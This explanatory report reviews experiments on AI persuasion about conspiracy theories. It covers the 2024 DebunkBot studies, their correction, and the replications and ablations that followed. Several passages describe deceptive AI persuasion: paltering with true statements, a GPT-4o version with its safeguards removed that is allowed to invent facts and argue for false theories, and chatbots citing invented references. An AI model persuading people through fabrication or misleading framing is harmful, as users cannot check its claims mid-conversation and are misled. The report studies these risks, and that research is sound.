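# Can truthful AI dialogue change beliefs as strongly and durably as deceptive AI persuasion?

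## What counts as truthful persuasion, deceptive persuasion and durable belief change?

AI persuasion is the use of a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, to change what a person believes or intends to do. Since 2024, psychologists have studied it mostly through experiments in which volunteers exchange typed messages with an AI for a few minutes about something they believe, and rate the belief before and after. Much of this work concerns conspiracy theories, which are claims that some group secretly arranged an event. In some experiments, the AI uses evidence to argue against a false theory. In others, researchers tell it to argue for one and may let it make up facts. People have changed their minds in both kinds of experiment, so it is an open question whether honest arguments have stronger or longer-lasting effects than deceptive ones.

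In a typical exchange about the attacks of 11 September 2001, a person tells the chatbot that hijacked planes could not have brought down the World Trade Center because jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. In the reply that Costello, Pennycook and Rand describe in *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, the Slovenian edition of their essay for MIT Technology Review, their chatbot agrees that the fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel. It then cites the American Institute of Steel Construction, which says burning jet fuel gets hot enough to reduce steel's strength by more than half, easily enough to bring down such a tower. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit, and that the fires burned at such temperatures for over an hour in the South Tower and nearly two hours in the North Tower.

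The reply addresses the reason this person gave, whereas a general leaflet on the attacks might never mention steel. A conversation in which the AI answers the specific reasons and evidence a person offers is called a tailored dialogue, and the one belief the person names and discusses is called the focal belief.

### Truthful and deceptive persuasion

Truthful persuasion is an attempt to change a belief by using only accurate claims to argue for a conclusion the evidence supports. The reply about steel meets both conditions. Deceptive persuasion is an attempt to produce a false belief through false statements or misleading use of true ones. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, which requires the deception to succeed. Counting attempts is more useful for experiments, because an AI's failure to convince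 anyone of a hoax is still worth recording.

Lying is narrower than deceiving. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as telling someone else something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. Someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith is therefore not lying. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner lies when he tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, because he thinks this is false, even though the comrade turns out to be there.

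This definition is hard to apply to a chatbot because whether language models believe anything is disputed. Experimenters get around this by writing the intention into the AI's instructions ("argue that this theory is true") and checking its statements against the facts. In this literature, "truthful" therefore means accurate. An AI that makes an honest mistake while correcting a false belief has not deceived anyone in Carson's sense, but the conversation no longer counts as purely truthful persuasion.

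Some deception involves no false statement. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. In its example, a recruiter has interviewed ten people for a job and found that only one, Claire, can do it. While negotiating with her, he says that more than 100 people applied and that he interviewed the ten with the strongest credentials. Both statements are true, but she will probably conclude that he has good alternatives. He would have been lying if he had told her he would happily hire any of three others. The paper also recognises lies by omission, such as staying silent when Claire remarks that he must have many qualified candidates. Under the encyclopedia's traditional definition, that silence is not a lie because he has made no statement. Paltering is the form of misleading omission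 most relevant to conversational AI, which is always making statements.

The jet-fuel argument shows how true claims can lead to a false conclusion. Its premise, that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel, has claim-level truth, and the chatbot says so. But the argument lacks conclusion-level truth. It concludes that the planes could not have brought down the towers, which is false because steel that has lost half its strength can give way without melting. Someone who sincerely repeats the argument is mistaken, whereas a person, or an AI under instructions, who knows about weakened steel and leaves it out is paltering.

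*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) calls the two levels "local" and "global" truth and measures both. A separate AI system with web search scored each checkable claim in the conversations from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, and scores under 40 counted as false. The same system rated 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories false and 2% true. Using an AI to grade an AI is a weakness, though the researchers cite earlier work in which this grader agreed closely with human fact-checkers.

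False claims can also move people towards a true belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, stripped of its safeguards and permitted to lie, argue against conspiracy theories, and about 12% of its checkable claims were false. People in those conversations could end up closer to the truth about the theory itself but misinformed about the reasons to reject it. Debunking (arguing against a conspiracy theory) is therefore not always truthful persuasion. Bunking, the researchers' word for arguing in favour of one, is nearly always deceptive because nearly all the theories are false, though some plots did happen, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme.

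### Measuring a change of belief

Most of the experiments follow the procedure in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, September 2024). A participant describes a theory in her own words and gives her evidence for it. The AI summarizes this in one sentence, which she rates from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The experimenters then randomly assign her to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, the AI argues against her theory. In the control group, it talks with her about something unrelated, which in this study was the American medical system, the merits of cats and dogs, or her experiences with firefighters. After three rounds of conversation, she rates the same sentence again. Some studies by other teams use a scale from 1 to 5.

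If a person's belief falls from 80 to 60, it has fallen by 20 points, or 25%. From a starting point of 40, the same 20-point fall would be 50%. Reports often switch between points and percentages, which are easy to confuse. The abstract of the 2024 article gives a reduction of about 20%, which in its first experiment meant a fall 16.8 points larger than the control group's. These are the original figures. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the article's screening rules did not match the published analysis and that the public dataset contained stray rows. The three researchers deposited corrected files in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*.

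The control group is there because ratings drift by themselves. Someone who rated a theory at 83 may rate it at 79 ten minutes later, just from thinking about it again. If the treatment group falls from 80 to 60 and the control group from 80 to 79, the treatment's effect is 19 points. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues left this comparison out of their 2026 experiments because ratings in earlier control groups had hardly changed, so their figures are simple before-and-after changes. This is reasonable, but it assumes that ratings would have been as stable in the new experiments.

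To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely participants' ratings are spread. This gives the standardised effect size, d (a similar measure, g, adds a small correction for sample size). An effect of 19 points gives a d of 0.95 if the standard deviation is 20, but 0.5 if it is 38. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

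Because d depends on the spread, it also depends on which participants the researchers admitted. The 2024 study admitted only people who rated their theory above the midpoint, and its second experiment found an effect of 12.3 points, for a d of 0.79 in the original figures. The 2026 study recruited people who were unsure about their theory, so almost everyone began near the middle. In that study, GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points, for a g of 1.06. The standardized effect was larger in the 2026 study even though people moved about the same number of points, so points are usually the safer comparison within this family of studies.

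Measuring durability requires at least one more rating, days or months later. Persistence is the share of the immediate belief change, measured against a control group, that remains at the later date. Continuing the example, suppose that two months on the treatment group averages 64 and the control group 78. The difference has fallen from 19 points to 14, so persistence is about 74%. The control group is still needed because a news story may have shifted everyone's beliefs in the meantime. High persistence means little if the first effect was tiny, since a one-point change that stays at one point has 100% persistence.

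Two things can make such a result look stronger than it is. The first is dropout, because the participants who come back may be the ones the conversation impressed. Costello and colleagues ran a severe check for this in 2024, counting everyone who dropped out as having returned to their starting belief. The second is the demand effect, a change in answers that comes from guessing what the researchers want. Having the control group chat about firefighters does not remove it, because that chat gives no hint about what participants should think of their theory, while the eight-minute treatment conversation does. In their 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues cite evidence that demand effects are small in online experiments. They add that in their own data bunking raised belief but did little to raise people's willingness to post about the theory, whereas a simple wish to please should have raised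 both. The argument has some force, though people may be more willing to please a researcher with a private rating than with a public post.

### Why false beliefs last

Before 2024, the more common explanation was that some people take up conspiracy theories to meet psychological needs for control over their circumstances, certainty, security and a feeling of being unusual. Others, on this view, hold a theory because their group does, and would lose part of their identity by giving it up. Either way, they have a motive to dismiss contrary facts, a habit psychologists call motivated reasoning, so facts don't persuade them. Rand summarized the field for MIT Sloan by saying that people "are motivated to ignore evidence because these beliefs fulfill some psychological need."

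The rival explanation is that believers have rarely seen good evidence. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it mistaken, and can keep arguing longer than a sceptic who knows only that the theory is wrong. Two people may also believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may fail to address why one or both of them believe it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand hold this view, and their essay describes many believers as fairly reasonable but misinformed.

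Earlier research does not settle whether conspiracy beliefs resist correction. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a pooled analysis in which fact-checking and alternative explanations reduced conspiracy beliefs modestly. That modest effect could be read as resistance, but Costello and colleagues (2024) pointed out that much of the older research tested other things, such as showing a theory and its rebuttal to people who had not believed the theory.

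A tailored conversation full of evidence is a better test because the two views predict different results. If needs and identity hold a belief in place, the conversation should have no effect, or one that soon wears off. If the trouble was poor evidence, belief should fall and stay down. The 2024 experiments matched the second prediction, and Bonnefon and Bago (2024) wrote in *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, that the results challenge conventional wisdom. A belief that marks out a political side is a harder case for the identity view. The experiment in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) gave Republicans accurate information about US elections and durably raised their belief that the 2020 and 2024 votes were free of widespread fraud. Previous studies had failed to bring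 such beliefs into line with the evidence.

After these results, it seems hard to maintain that facts cannot change such beliefs, but identity may still make facts less persuasive. In the 2024 study, the effect was smaller among people who called their theory important to their view of the world, although it did not vanish even in the most committed group. Costello and colleagues allow that needs and motives may play some part in how such beliefs form, but someone could adopt a theory because it is comforting and later drop it because of an argument.

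### When people cannot check the AI

The second view is good news for anyone who wants to correct false beliefs, but it also implies that misleading evidence may persuade people just as readily as sound evidence if it looks equally strong and specific. Costello and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that AI persuasion works this way because people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation." For example, few people know the strength of steel at various temperatures, so someone reading the chatbot's reply about the towers would have to stop, find the engineering institute's guidance and understand it to tell whether the chatbot had reported it correctly.

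She would face the same problem with health questions. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes an audit in which two experts rated five popular chatbots' answers on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They judged 49.6% of the answers problematic. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references, and some citations were invented, so the references were not a reliable way to check the answers. The researchers tested the chatbots in February 2025, and current models may well do better. In a second study, covered in HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), ChatGPT judged more than 700 scientific claims true or false and was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers asked it an identical question ten times, it sometimes answered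 "true" five times and "false" five times. They warned that such a system can give persuasive explanations for wrong answers.

Those are mistakes, and nobody in either study told the chatbot to mislead. A company, a campaign or a government could give that instruction without the user seeing it. Checking facts would not always protect the user, because every statement in a piece of paltering is true, as is the claim that jet fuel does not burn hot enough to melt steel.

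## What did the 2024 conspiracy experiments find, and does the result survive its correction?

People can rarely check a chatbot's claims during a conversation, so Costello and colleagues had to show both that their 2024 dialogues lowered belief in conspiracy theories and that the AI did so with accurate claims. They had strong evidence that belief fell and a small check of the AI's accuracy. In 2026 they found errors that cast doubt on the numbers behind the drop in belief.

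### From a written theory to a second rating

Study 1, the first experiment, ran from 19 to 22 January 2024. The opening questions were completed by 1,055 Americans, recruited to resemble the census in age, gender, race and ethnicity. They rated 15 popular theories from a standard questionnaire, the Belief in Conspiracy Theories Inventory (BCTI), and did an unrelated task. Each person then named a theory they found credible and compelling, whether or not it was one of the 15, and said why it appealed to them. The next page repeated their answer and asked what specific evidence or events had first led them to believe the theory, and how they interpreted that evidence in relation to the usual explanation.

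GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, condensed these answers into one sentence. Participants rated the sentence and said whether it summarised their view accurately.

Costello and colleagues turned away 70 people whose writing was incoherent and 13 who failed attention checks. Of the 1,055 who remained, they analysed the 72.2% who believed in a conspiracy theory. They excluded 20.6% who named no theory or whose belief the AI did not classify as conspiratorial, 3.5% who rated their own theory below the midpoint, and 3.6% whose theory the AI had summarised wrongly. The results therefore describe people who already leaned towards a theory, and they depend on these rules having been applied as the article describes.

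The survey software then randomly assigned 60% of participants to the treatment group and 40% to the control group. Costello and colleagues told everyone that they would be talking to an AI, which might have weakened the treatment, because earlier studies had typically found people less receptive to corrections, advice and persuasion labeled as coming from an AI. But participants did not know the AI's purpose. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) note in *Just the Facts*, which reports later experiments, that the original instructions had described the AI as neutral, although the researchers had told it to "very effectively persuade" people out of their theory. In the later experiments, the effect held when they disclosed this goal beforehand.

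The researchers gave the AI the participant's theory, reasons and initial rating. The written reasons served as the first message of the conversation, so the AI began by answering them. The public can try the same procedure on a website called DebunkBot. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025), by an outside analyst who received the site's data from Costello, reproduces the site's instructions to the AI. They direct the AI to persuade the visitor that the belief is not supported, respond to the visitor's own reasoning and use simple language, but they include no requirement to be accurate. If the experiments used similar wording, any accuracy in the AI's arguments came from the model's training and OpenAI's safeguards rather than from an instruction to be truthful.

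The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The AI had no access to the internet. Its replies often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists, and each appeared all at once after a loading screen. Dollman found that most of the AI's messages on DebunkBot were longer than 400 words, while most visitors' messages were shorter than 50. This makes the exchange closer to a series of essays written for one reader than to an ordinary conversation. Dollman tried it himself, arguing that the COVID-19 virus leaked from a laboratory. He thought the AI was too willing to debate on his terms, and it gave its most convincing evidence only when he asked for the most damaging piece.

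Results in the control group did not differ significantly among its three unrelated topics, so the researchers pooled them.

### How far belief fell

In Study 1, belief in the focal theory fell by 21.43% in the treatment group and 1.04% in the control group. The groups differed by 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7; d = 1.15). The effect sizes here and below are the original 2024 figures.

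An average like this could come from nearly everyone moving a little or from some people moving a lot. After the conversation, 27.4% of the treatment group rated their theory below the midpoint of 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), the university's press release, describes about one in four participants as having "disavowed" the conspiracy. That word is too strong, because someone who went from 60 to 45 would count despite still being unsure. More accurately, about a quarter of the treatment group stopped leaning towards their theory, while nearly three-quarters still rated it at 50 or above.

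More people named a conspiracy theory in Study 1 than earlier surveys would predict, and the researchers worried that the 15 items at the start might have put such theories in their minds. For Study 2, they dropped the questionnaire, defined a conspiracy theory for participants, and asked whether they found any such theory compelling. They also disabled copying and pasting to make it harder for participants to have another chatbot write their answers. Of 2,286 Americans, 64.6% indicated belief in a theory.

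The effect in Study 2 was smaller, at 12.3 points (confidence interval 10.07 to 14.72, d = 0.79). Belief fell by 19.41% in the treatment group and 2.94% in the control group. The two studies' confidence intervals overlap only slightly, so the drop from 16.8 to 12.3 may not be due to chance alone. Study 2 changed the opening questions and used a slightly newer version of GPT-4 Turbo, and either could have made a difference.

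Both studies recruited from a pool of fairly attentive survey-takers, so Costello and colleagues ran a supplementary study through Lucid, a supplier whose participants are less attentive and mostly do non-academic surveys. The effect there was 10.99 points (5.88 to 16.09), for a d of 0.53. In points this is only slightly below Study 2, but the d is much lower, mostly because belief ratings were more widely spread in the Lucid sample, by about a third when calculated back from the published figures.

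The original estimates range from about 11 to 17 points. Earlier interventions against conspiracy beliefs had much smaller effects, averaging g = 0.16 across 273 pooled results. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, since many of those interventions had other goals.

The subject of the theory made little difference. The treatment significantly lowered belief in 11 of the 12 common types of theory that Costello and colleagues identified. The effect was 10.61 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.79 for theories about the COVID-19 pandemic. Both are near the Study 2 average, although one would expect party loyalty to protect these beliefs. The differences between types were not statistically significant, though some types probably had too few believers to detect a modest difference.

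### What the ratings captured

The ratings may have exaggerated the change, because participants rated a sentence that the AI had written from their own answers, and the sentence often included their evidence. Suppose someone's sentence was that the government must have destroyed the World Trade Center, since jet fuel cannot melt steel. If the AI convinced him that weakened steel can give way without melting, he might rate the sentence much lower and still believe that the government did it.

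Participants also explained their evidence before they first rated their belief. Explaining a belief in detail can expose gaps in it, so the order of the questions might have affected that first rating.

Costello and colleagues raised both objections in *Just the Facts* and tested them. One group of 164 people rated a sentence that left out their specific evidence, and another group of 137 rated their belief before explaining it. The researchers compared these groups with 333 people who went through a close copy of the original procedure, and they report that the effect was robust to both changes. They chose group sizes that gave an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a reduction of a fifth.

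The 2024 article includes another check, based on items with fixed wording. In Study 1, 303 participants had named a theory that closely resembled one of the 15 BCTI items, which they rated before and after the conversation. These items contained none of the participants' own evidence. On this measure the effect was 12.04 points (d = 0.70), compared with 16.8 for the full sample on the AI-written sentences. The two groups are not identical, so the gap is hard to interpret. Personal wording may have added a few points in Study 1, but most of the effect remains without it.

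### Committed and distrustful participants

The title of the 2024 article describes a durable reduction in conspiracy beliefs, and its abstract says the effect occurred even among people with "deeply entrenched beliefs." The second claim matters more for the dispute over whether psychological needs protect such beliefs, because almost any theory of belief is consistent with weakly held beliefs changing.

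Costello and colleagues measured entrenchment in three ways. The first was how strongly participants believed the theory at the start. The effect followed a U-shaped curve across starting beliefs, but this explained very little of the variation between people. The second was how important participants said the theory was to their worldview. Importance weakened the effect, and among those who gave the highest rating, the treatment lowered belief by only 5.84 points (confidence interval 0.33 to 11.35). The third was general conspiratorial thinking, measured by average belief in the BCTI theories. Among people in the top tenth, who endorsed nearly all 15 theories, the treatment still lowered belief by 9.07 points (2.73 to 15.44).

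So the claim holds for people who believe many conspiracy theories, but it is shakier for people who build their outlook around one. The 5.84-point effect is about a third of the Study 1 average, and its interval starts at 0.33, so it almost includes zero. The researchers also ran a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates the effect for people with each combination of characteristics. For participants who called their theory extremely important, it gave estimates between 4.5 and 17.7 points, with a median of 9.7. These estimates are more encouraging, but the method draws on data from similar participants, so it tends to pull estimates for unusual groups towards the average.

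Participants with more trust in generative AI or in institutions changed their beliefs more. Age, education, religion and political orientation had no consistent influence when the researchers tested all the characteristics together. Distrust of AI weakened the effect but did not remove it. The causal forest estimated reductions of 6.7 to 13.6 points for participants with minimal trust in AI, and 6.56 to 20.54 points across all the subgroups it identified.

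These are still people who answer surveys for money and agreed to discuss their theory. Costello and colleagues say they did not test people who attend events or belong to groups devoted to a conspiracy theory, and they doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. Someone can rate their belief at 100 on a survey without having lost friends over it or spent years promoting it. The experiments provide little evidence about how an AI would fare with the most active believers.

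### Other theories and intentions

A conversation about one theory also lowered belief in theories it did not cover. In Study 1, participants rated the 15 BCTI theories again at the end, and the researchers left out the focal theory if it was one of them. Average belief in the rest fell by 3.05 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.64 points in the control group (d = 0.21). Many participants had not believed most of these theories at the start, so their ratings had little room to fall. For theories participants had rated above the midpoint, belief fell by 9.39 points in the treatment group and 3.32 in the control group (d = 0.53).

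Costello and colleagues take the drop in belief in other conspiracy theories as a sign that participants had seriously considered the AI's arguments. Someone who learns that one impressive list of evidence was mistaken may well become more careful about similar lists. But a demand effect could produce the same pattern, since participants who worked out that the researchers wanted less belief in conspiracy theories would lower all their ratings. This alternative seems more plausible for the spillover than for the other results, because the AI gave no arguments about the other theories.

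Study 2 measured participants' intentions. After the AI argued against their theory, they were more inclined to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted it (a standardised effect of 0.39) and to ignore or argue against people who believed it (0.42). They were slightly less inclined to join a protest in support of the theory (−0.12), but this difference was not statistically significant. Few had intended to protest before the conversation, so there was little room for a decrease. The study did not record whether participants later unfollowed an account or argued with a friend.

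### Whether the AI told the truth

Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess every claim GPT-4 Turbo made in representative conversations from each of the 11 main groups of theories. Of the 128 claims, the fact-checker rated 127 (99.2%) true, one misleading and none false, and found none with a liberal or conservative bias.

Finding no false claims among the 128 checked is good evidence that they were rare, but the sample was small, given that over a thousand people talked with the AI and each conversation contained several long replies. Even if the 128 claims were chosen at random, the result would be compatible with about 2% of all claims being false. Only one person rated the claims, and checking them one at a time would not necessarily reveal paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. This hardly matters for most of the theories, because the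 evidence supports the AI's conclusion. But in the 1.2% of cases where a participant named a real conspiracy, the AI's instructions had it argue for a false conclusion, even if its individual claims were accurate.

With that small exception, the 2024 experiments are a reasonable test of how well accurate arguments work when an AI is instructed to persuade people. They did not include an AI that argued for falsehoods, so they cannot show whether honest arguments work better than dishonest ones. Costello and colleagues acknowledged this in the original article, calling the comparison an outstanding question and suggesting that a model free to invent things might be more persuasive than GPT-4.

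### The correction

In February 2026, the publisher of *Science* awarded the three researchers the Newcomb Cleveland Prize for this article. A few months later, the journal attached a warning to it. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers had told *Science* about the problems the month before the warning appeared.

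The notice, which Phelan summarises, concerns the mismatch between the article's screening rules and its published analysis code, and the stray rows that an error in merging code added to the public dataset. These faults made it difficult for others to reproduce some of the exact values in the article. The researchers gave *Science* a corrected analysis that started from the raw data, and the journal began to evaluate it. An expression of concern means that a journal is looking into a problem. It is not a retraction, and this one contains no accusation of misconduct.

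The article gives two different sample sizes for the Study 1 analysis. The main text reports 72.2% of 1,055 people, which is about 762, but the methods section reports 774. The article discloses that the 774 include people from a pilot run before the researchers registered their plan for the study. The notice does not list individual errors, so it is unclear whether this discrepancy is among them.

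The rules described in the article all concern things participants did before the AI began to argue, such as describing a theory or passing an attention check. Applying such a rule too loosely to both groups would mean that the average effect describes a somewhat different set of people, but the comparison between treatment and control would remain fair. Applying it more loosely to one group than the other would be worse, but the notice does not describe such a fault. The effect of the spliced rows is harder to judge from the outside because it would depend on what they contained and which group they fell into.

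At the end of September 2026, Costello and colleagues deposited corrected data in Dryad, a public repository where the 2024 files remain available for comparison. The new files document each stage of the screening, including how the researchers chose among repeated attempts by the same person and which test entries they removed. A companion package on Zenodo, another repository, contains the code, a detailed ledger of the corrections, a summary table and the replacement supplementary materials.

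The archive's description gives corrected sample sizes and an overall percentage, but not the two main effects in points. The table lists the archive's figures separately from the original ones.

| | Original article, 2024 | Corrected archive, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Believers in Study 1 | 774 | 748 after screening |
| Believers in Study 2 | 1,416 (total minus Study 1) | 1,346 after screening |
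| Both studies | 2,190 | 2,094 after screening, of whom 2,044 had ratings before and after |
| Overall fall in belief | About 20% | About 20% |
| Study 1 effect against control | 16.8 points, d = 1.15 | No new value in the archive's description |
| Study 2 effect against control | 12.3 points, d = 0.79 | No new value in the archive's description |
| Intention to protest | Study 2, no significant effect | Second wave of Study 2 only |

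The corrected samples are about 3% smaller in Study 1 and 5% smaller in Study 2, and changes this small are unlikely to overturn the main result. Even if all 26 people missing from the corrected Study 1 had been in the treatment group and had gone from complete certainty to complete disbelief, removing them would still leave an effect of about 12 points. This estimate is rough, because the correction may have removed more than 26 people and restored others, but the original effect is large enough to remain substantial despite considerable error.

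According to Phelan, the researchers report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch, while *Science* was still evaluating the new analysis, that none of the findings or conclusions would change. He is describing his own work, so the public files, which let others check his claim, are a better reason for confidence than his assurance.

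The archive also shows a smaller discrepancy between the 2024 article and its code. According to the article, the main analysis used robust standard errors, which allow the spread of results to differ between groups. The original code used ordinary "model-based" errors, which assume a similar spread in both groups, and the corrected analysis does too. This choice affects only the uncertainty around the estimated effect, and it could not plausibly matter for an effect of 16.8 points with a lower limit of 13.8.

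The correction could matter for weaker results. The finding for people who called their theory extremely important is the most likely to change. Its lower limit is only 0.33 points, so a few participants more or fewer might make it statistically insignificant. I would be wary of citing it as proof that the AI persuades the most committed believers, at least until someone has recalculated it from the corrected files. The result on protest intentions loses part of its sample, but it was not significant before the correction either. The central finding, that a short conversation substantially lowered belief on average, looks secure, but the exact values of 16.8 and 12.3 should be labeled "original" wherever they appear.

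### New participants

Reanalysing the same data can check the researchers' calculations, but only new experiments can show whether the effect appears again. Errors in the old dataset cannot affect the new results.

The same three researchers have run two replications. In the experiments in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues analysed 2,193 people and again found that the dialogues substantially reduced belief. The second replication compared 336 people who went through the standard dialogue with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, with a control group of 203 who talked about the original three unrelated topics. The researchers still report the original values of d, 0.79 and 1.15, for their 2024 effects. The replications show that the 2024 result was not a fluke of one dataset or one model, but they cannot show that another team would find the same.

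People who used the DebunkBot website were unpaid. The site had received more than 30,000 visitors by January 2025, although most left without finishing a conversation. In the data that Dollman analysed, 61% of participants became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common pair of ratings, given by 9% of participants, was 100 both before and after the conversation.

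The data cannot show whether the 17% reflects a backfire, in which the AI's arguments strengthened people's beliefs. There was no control group, so no one knows how many visitors would have raised their rating after an unrelated chat about cats and dogs. The rating slider started at 50, so some people who appeared unsure both times had probably just clicked through. Others were probably joking. Visitors also differed from the American public: their average age was 48, 89% were white, 68% leaned Democratic, and more had doctorates than had only a high-school diploma. Dollman adds that the site invites people to test their beliefs against an AI, which may make keeping one's opinion feel like winning. Most people still moved in the direction expected from the experiments, but the website data cannot show how much of that movement the AI caused.

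Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the article's results in two independent experiments. This is the most relevant outside evidence because a different team collected the data. But Retraction Watch gives only his statement, with no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is much better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is. Nyhan also thought that journals should rerun an article's results from the authors' data and code before accepting it, which might have caught the faults before publication.

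## Do the dialogues work through evidence, tailoring or deference to the AI?

Several features of the 2024 conversations could each have changed people's minds. The AI gave many specific facts, answered each person's stated reasons and stayed polite, and the researchers had introduced it as neutral. Some participants may also have lowered their belief ratings just to please the researchers. Which explanation is right matters for the comparison with deceptive AI, because politeness or apparent neutrality would help an AI arguing for a false theory as much as one arguing against it.

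These explanations lead to different predictions. If specific facts are responsible, removing them should shrink the effect, while changing the tone should matter little. If tailoring to a person's own reasons is responsible, an equally factual message written for a general audience should work much less well. If rapport is responsible, a friendly AI should still persuade people without facts, and a debate should work poorly. If people defer to a machine they think is neutral, the effect should shrink when they learn that the AI is meant to change their minds or when they think a human is writing. Deference also implies that the AI could talk people out of true theories. If ratings fall because of demand effects, they should fall whenever the AI clearly rejects the theory, even if its arguments are weak.

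### Removing one feature at a time

Costello and colleagues tested many of these predictions in the first experiment of *Just the Facts*. They randomly assigned participants to one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. One version closely copied the original, and each of the others changed one feature. The figures below come from the revised paper, which analyses 1,290 participants; the 2025 preprint reported on 1,297. No group talked about an unrelated topic, so the falls in belief are before-and-after changes.

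| Version (participants) | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief, in points (95% interval) | Difference from the standard version, adjusted for starting belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (333) | Nothing | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | |
| Just-the-Facts (127) | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Concise (137) | Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
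| Adversarial (131) | Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Overt (132) | Told participants the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Abstracted Summary (164) | Left the participant's evidence out of the rated sentence | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Belief-First Rating (137) | Asked for the rating before the detailed evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
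| No Facts (129) | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

Only the No Facts version clearly weakened the effect, by about two-thirds. Among people who began above the midpoint, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the standard version. The instructions barred the AI from using "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations, and/or reason-based persuasion strategies", but still told it to make clear that it believed the theory was false. GPT-4 instead used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. In 91% of its first messages, it asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 11 September. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

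The 2025 preprint described the No Facts result as a null effect, whereas the revised paper reports a small fall in belief. These descriptions differ less than they seem to. In the paper's second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic. If ratings drifted by the same amount in this experiment, the No Facts conversation lowered belief by only about 2.4 points, and the standard one by about 9.5.

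This version is also the best evidence against demand effects. Its participants could see that the AI rejected their theory as easily as those in the standard version could, so a simple wish to please should have lowered their ratings just as much. Their ratings fell by about a third as much, which suggests that this wish explains at most a third of the standard effect. The Overt version told people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, which should have strengthened a demand effect, but their ratings fell, if anything, slightly less. Neither test rules out a subtler demand effect. People who want to appear reasonable might feel obliged to lower their ratings after a page of evidence, but not after a sentimental story, even if they haven't changed their minds.

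Rapport explains much less. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score the AI's first messages for features such as finding common ground. The No Facts messages scored almost the same on rapport as the standard ones, yet they changed few minds. The Just-the-Facts messages scored 1.42 standard deviations lower on rapport than the standard ones but changed beliefs about as much.

The second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation was necessary. Some participants instead read a single message that answered their reasons, and could not reply. The full conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the single message by 10.3 points more. The single message therefore had about 79% of the full effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may add something or nothing. More people dropped out of the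 full conversation (5.1%) than the single message (0.8%), but the results held when the researchers assumed that the dropouts' beliefs had not changed.

The other versions produced similar results, but the groups were too small to reliably detect differences of less than 6 or 7 points. A polite tone or an appearance of neutrality could therefore add 2 or 3 points without being detected. Costello and colleagues claim only that none of these features is necessary for a large effect, and their data support that. They did not test removing several features at once.

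### Facts, sources and the person's own reasons

The No Facts instruction removed specific facts, citations, alternative explanations and logical argument all at once, so the experiment shows that they matter as a group but not which of them matter. To investigate this, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies, which they grouped into five families. Scoring one standard deviation higher on facts and rebuttal was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief, and scoring one standard deviation higher on citing sources and experts was associated with a further 3.2-point fall. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had associations close to zero.

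These are correlations, and one AI was grading another. In the 2025 preprint, reasoning was the only strategy that significantly explained the change. In the revised analysis, citing credible institutions and expert consensus is also associated with the change, and the two associations do not differ significantly. This complicates the evidential explanation, since a reader who accepts a claim because the National Institute of Standards and Technology made it is responding to evidence but also deferring to the institute.

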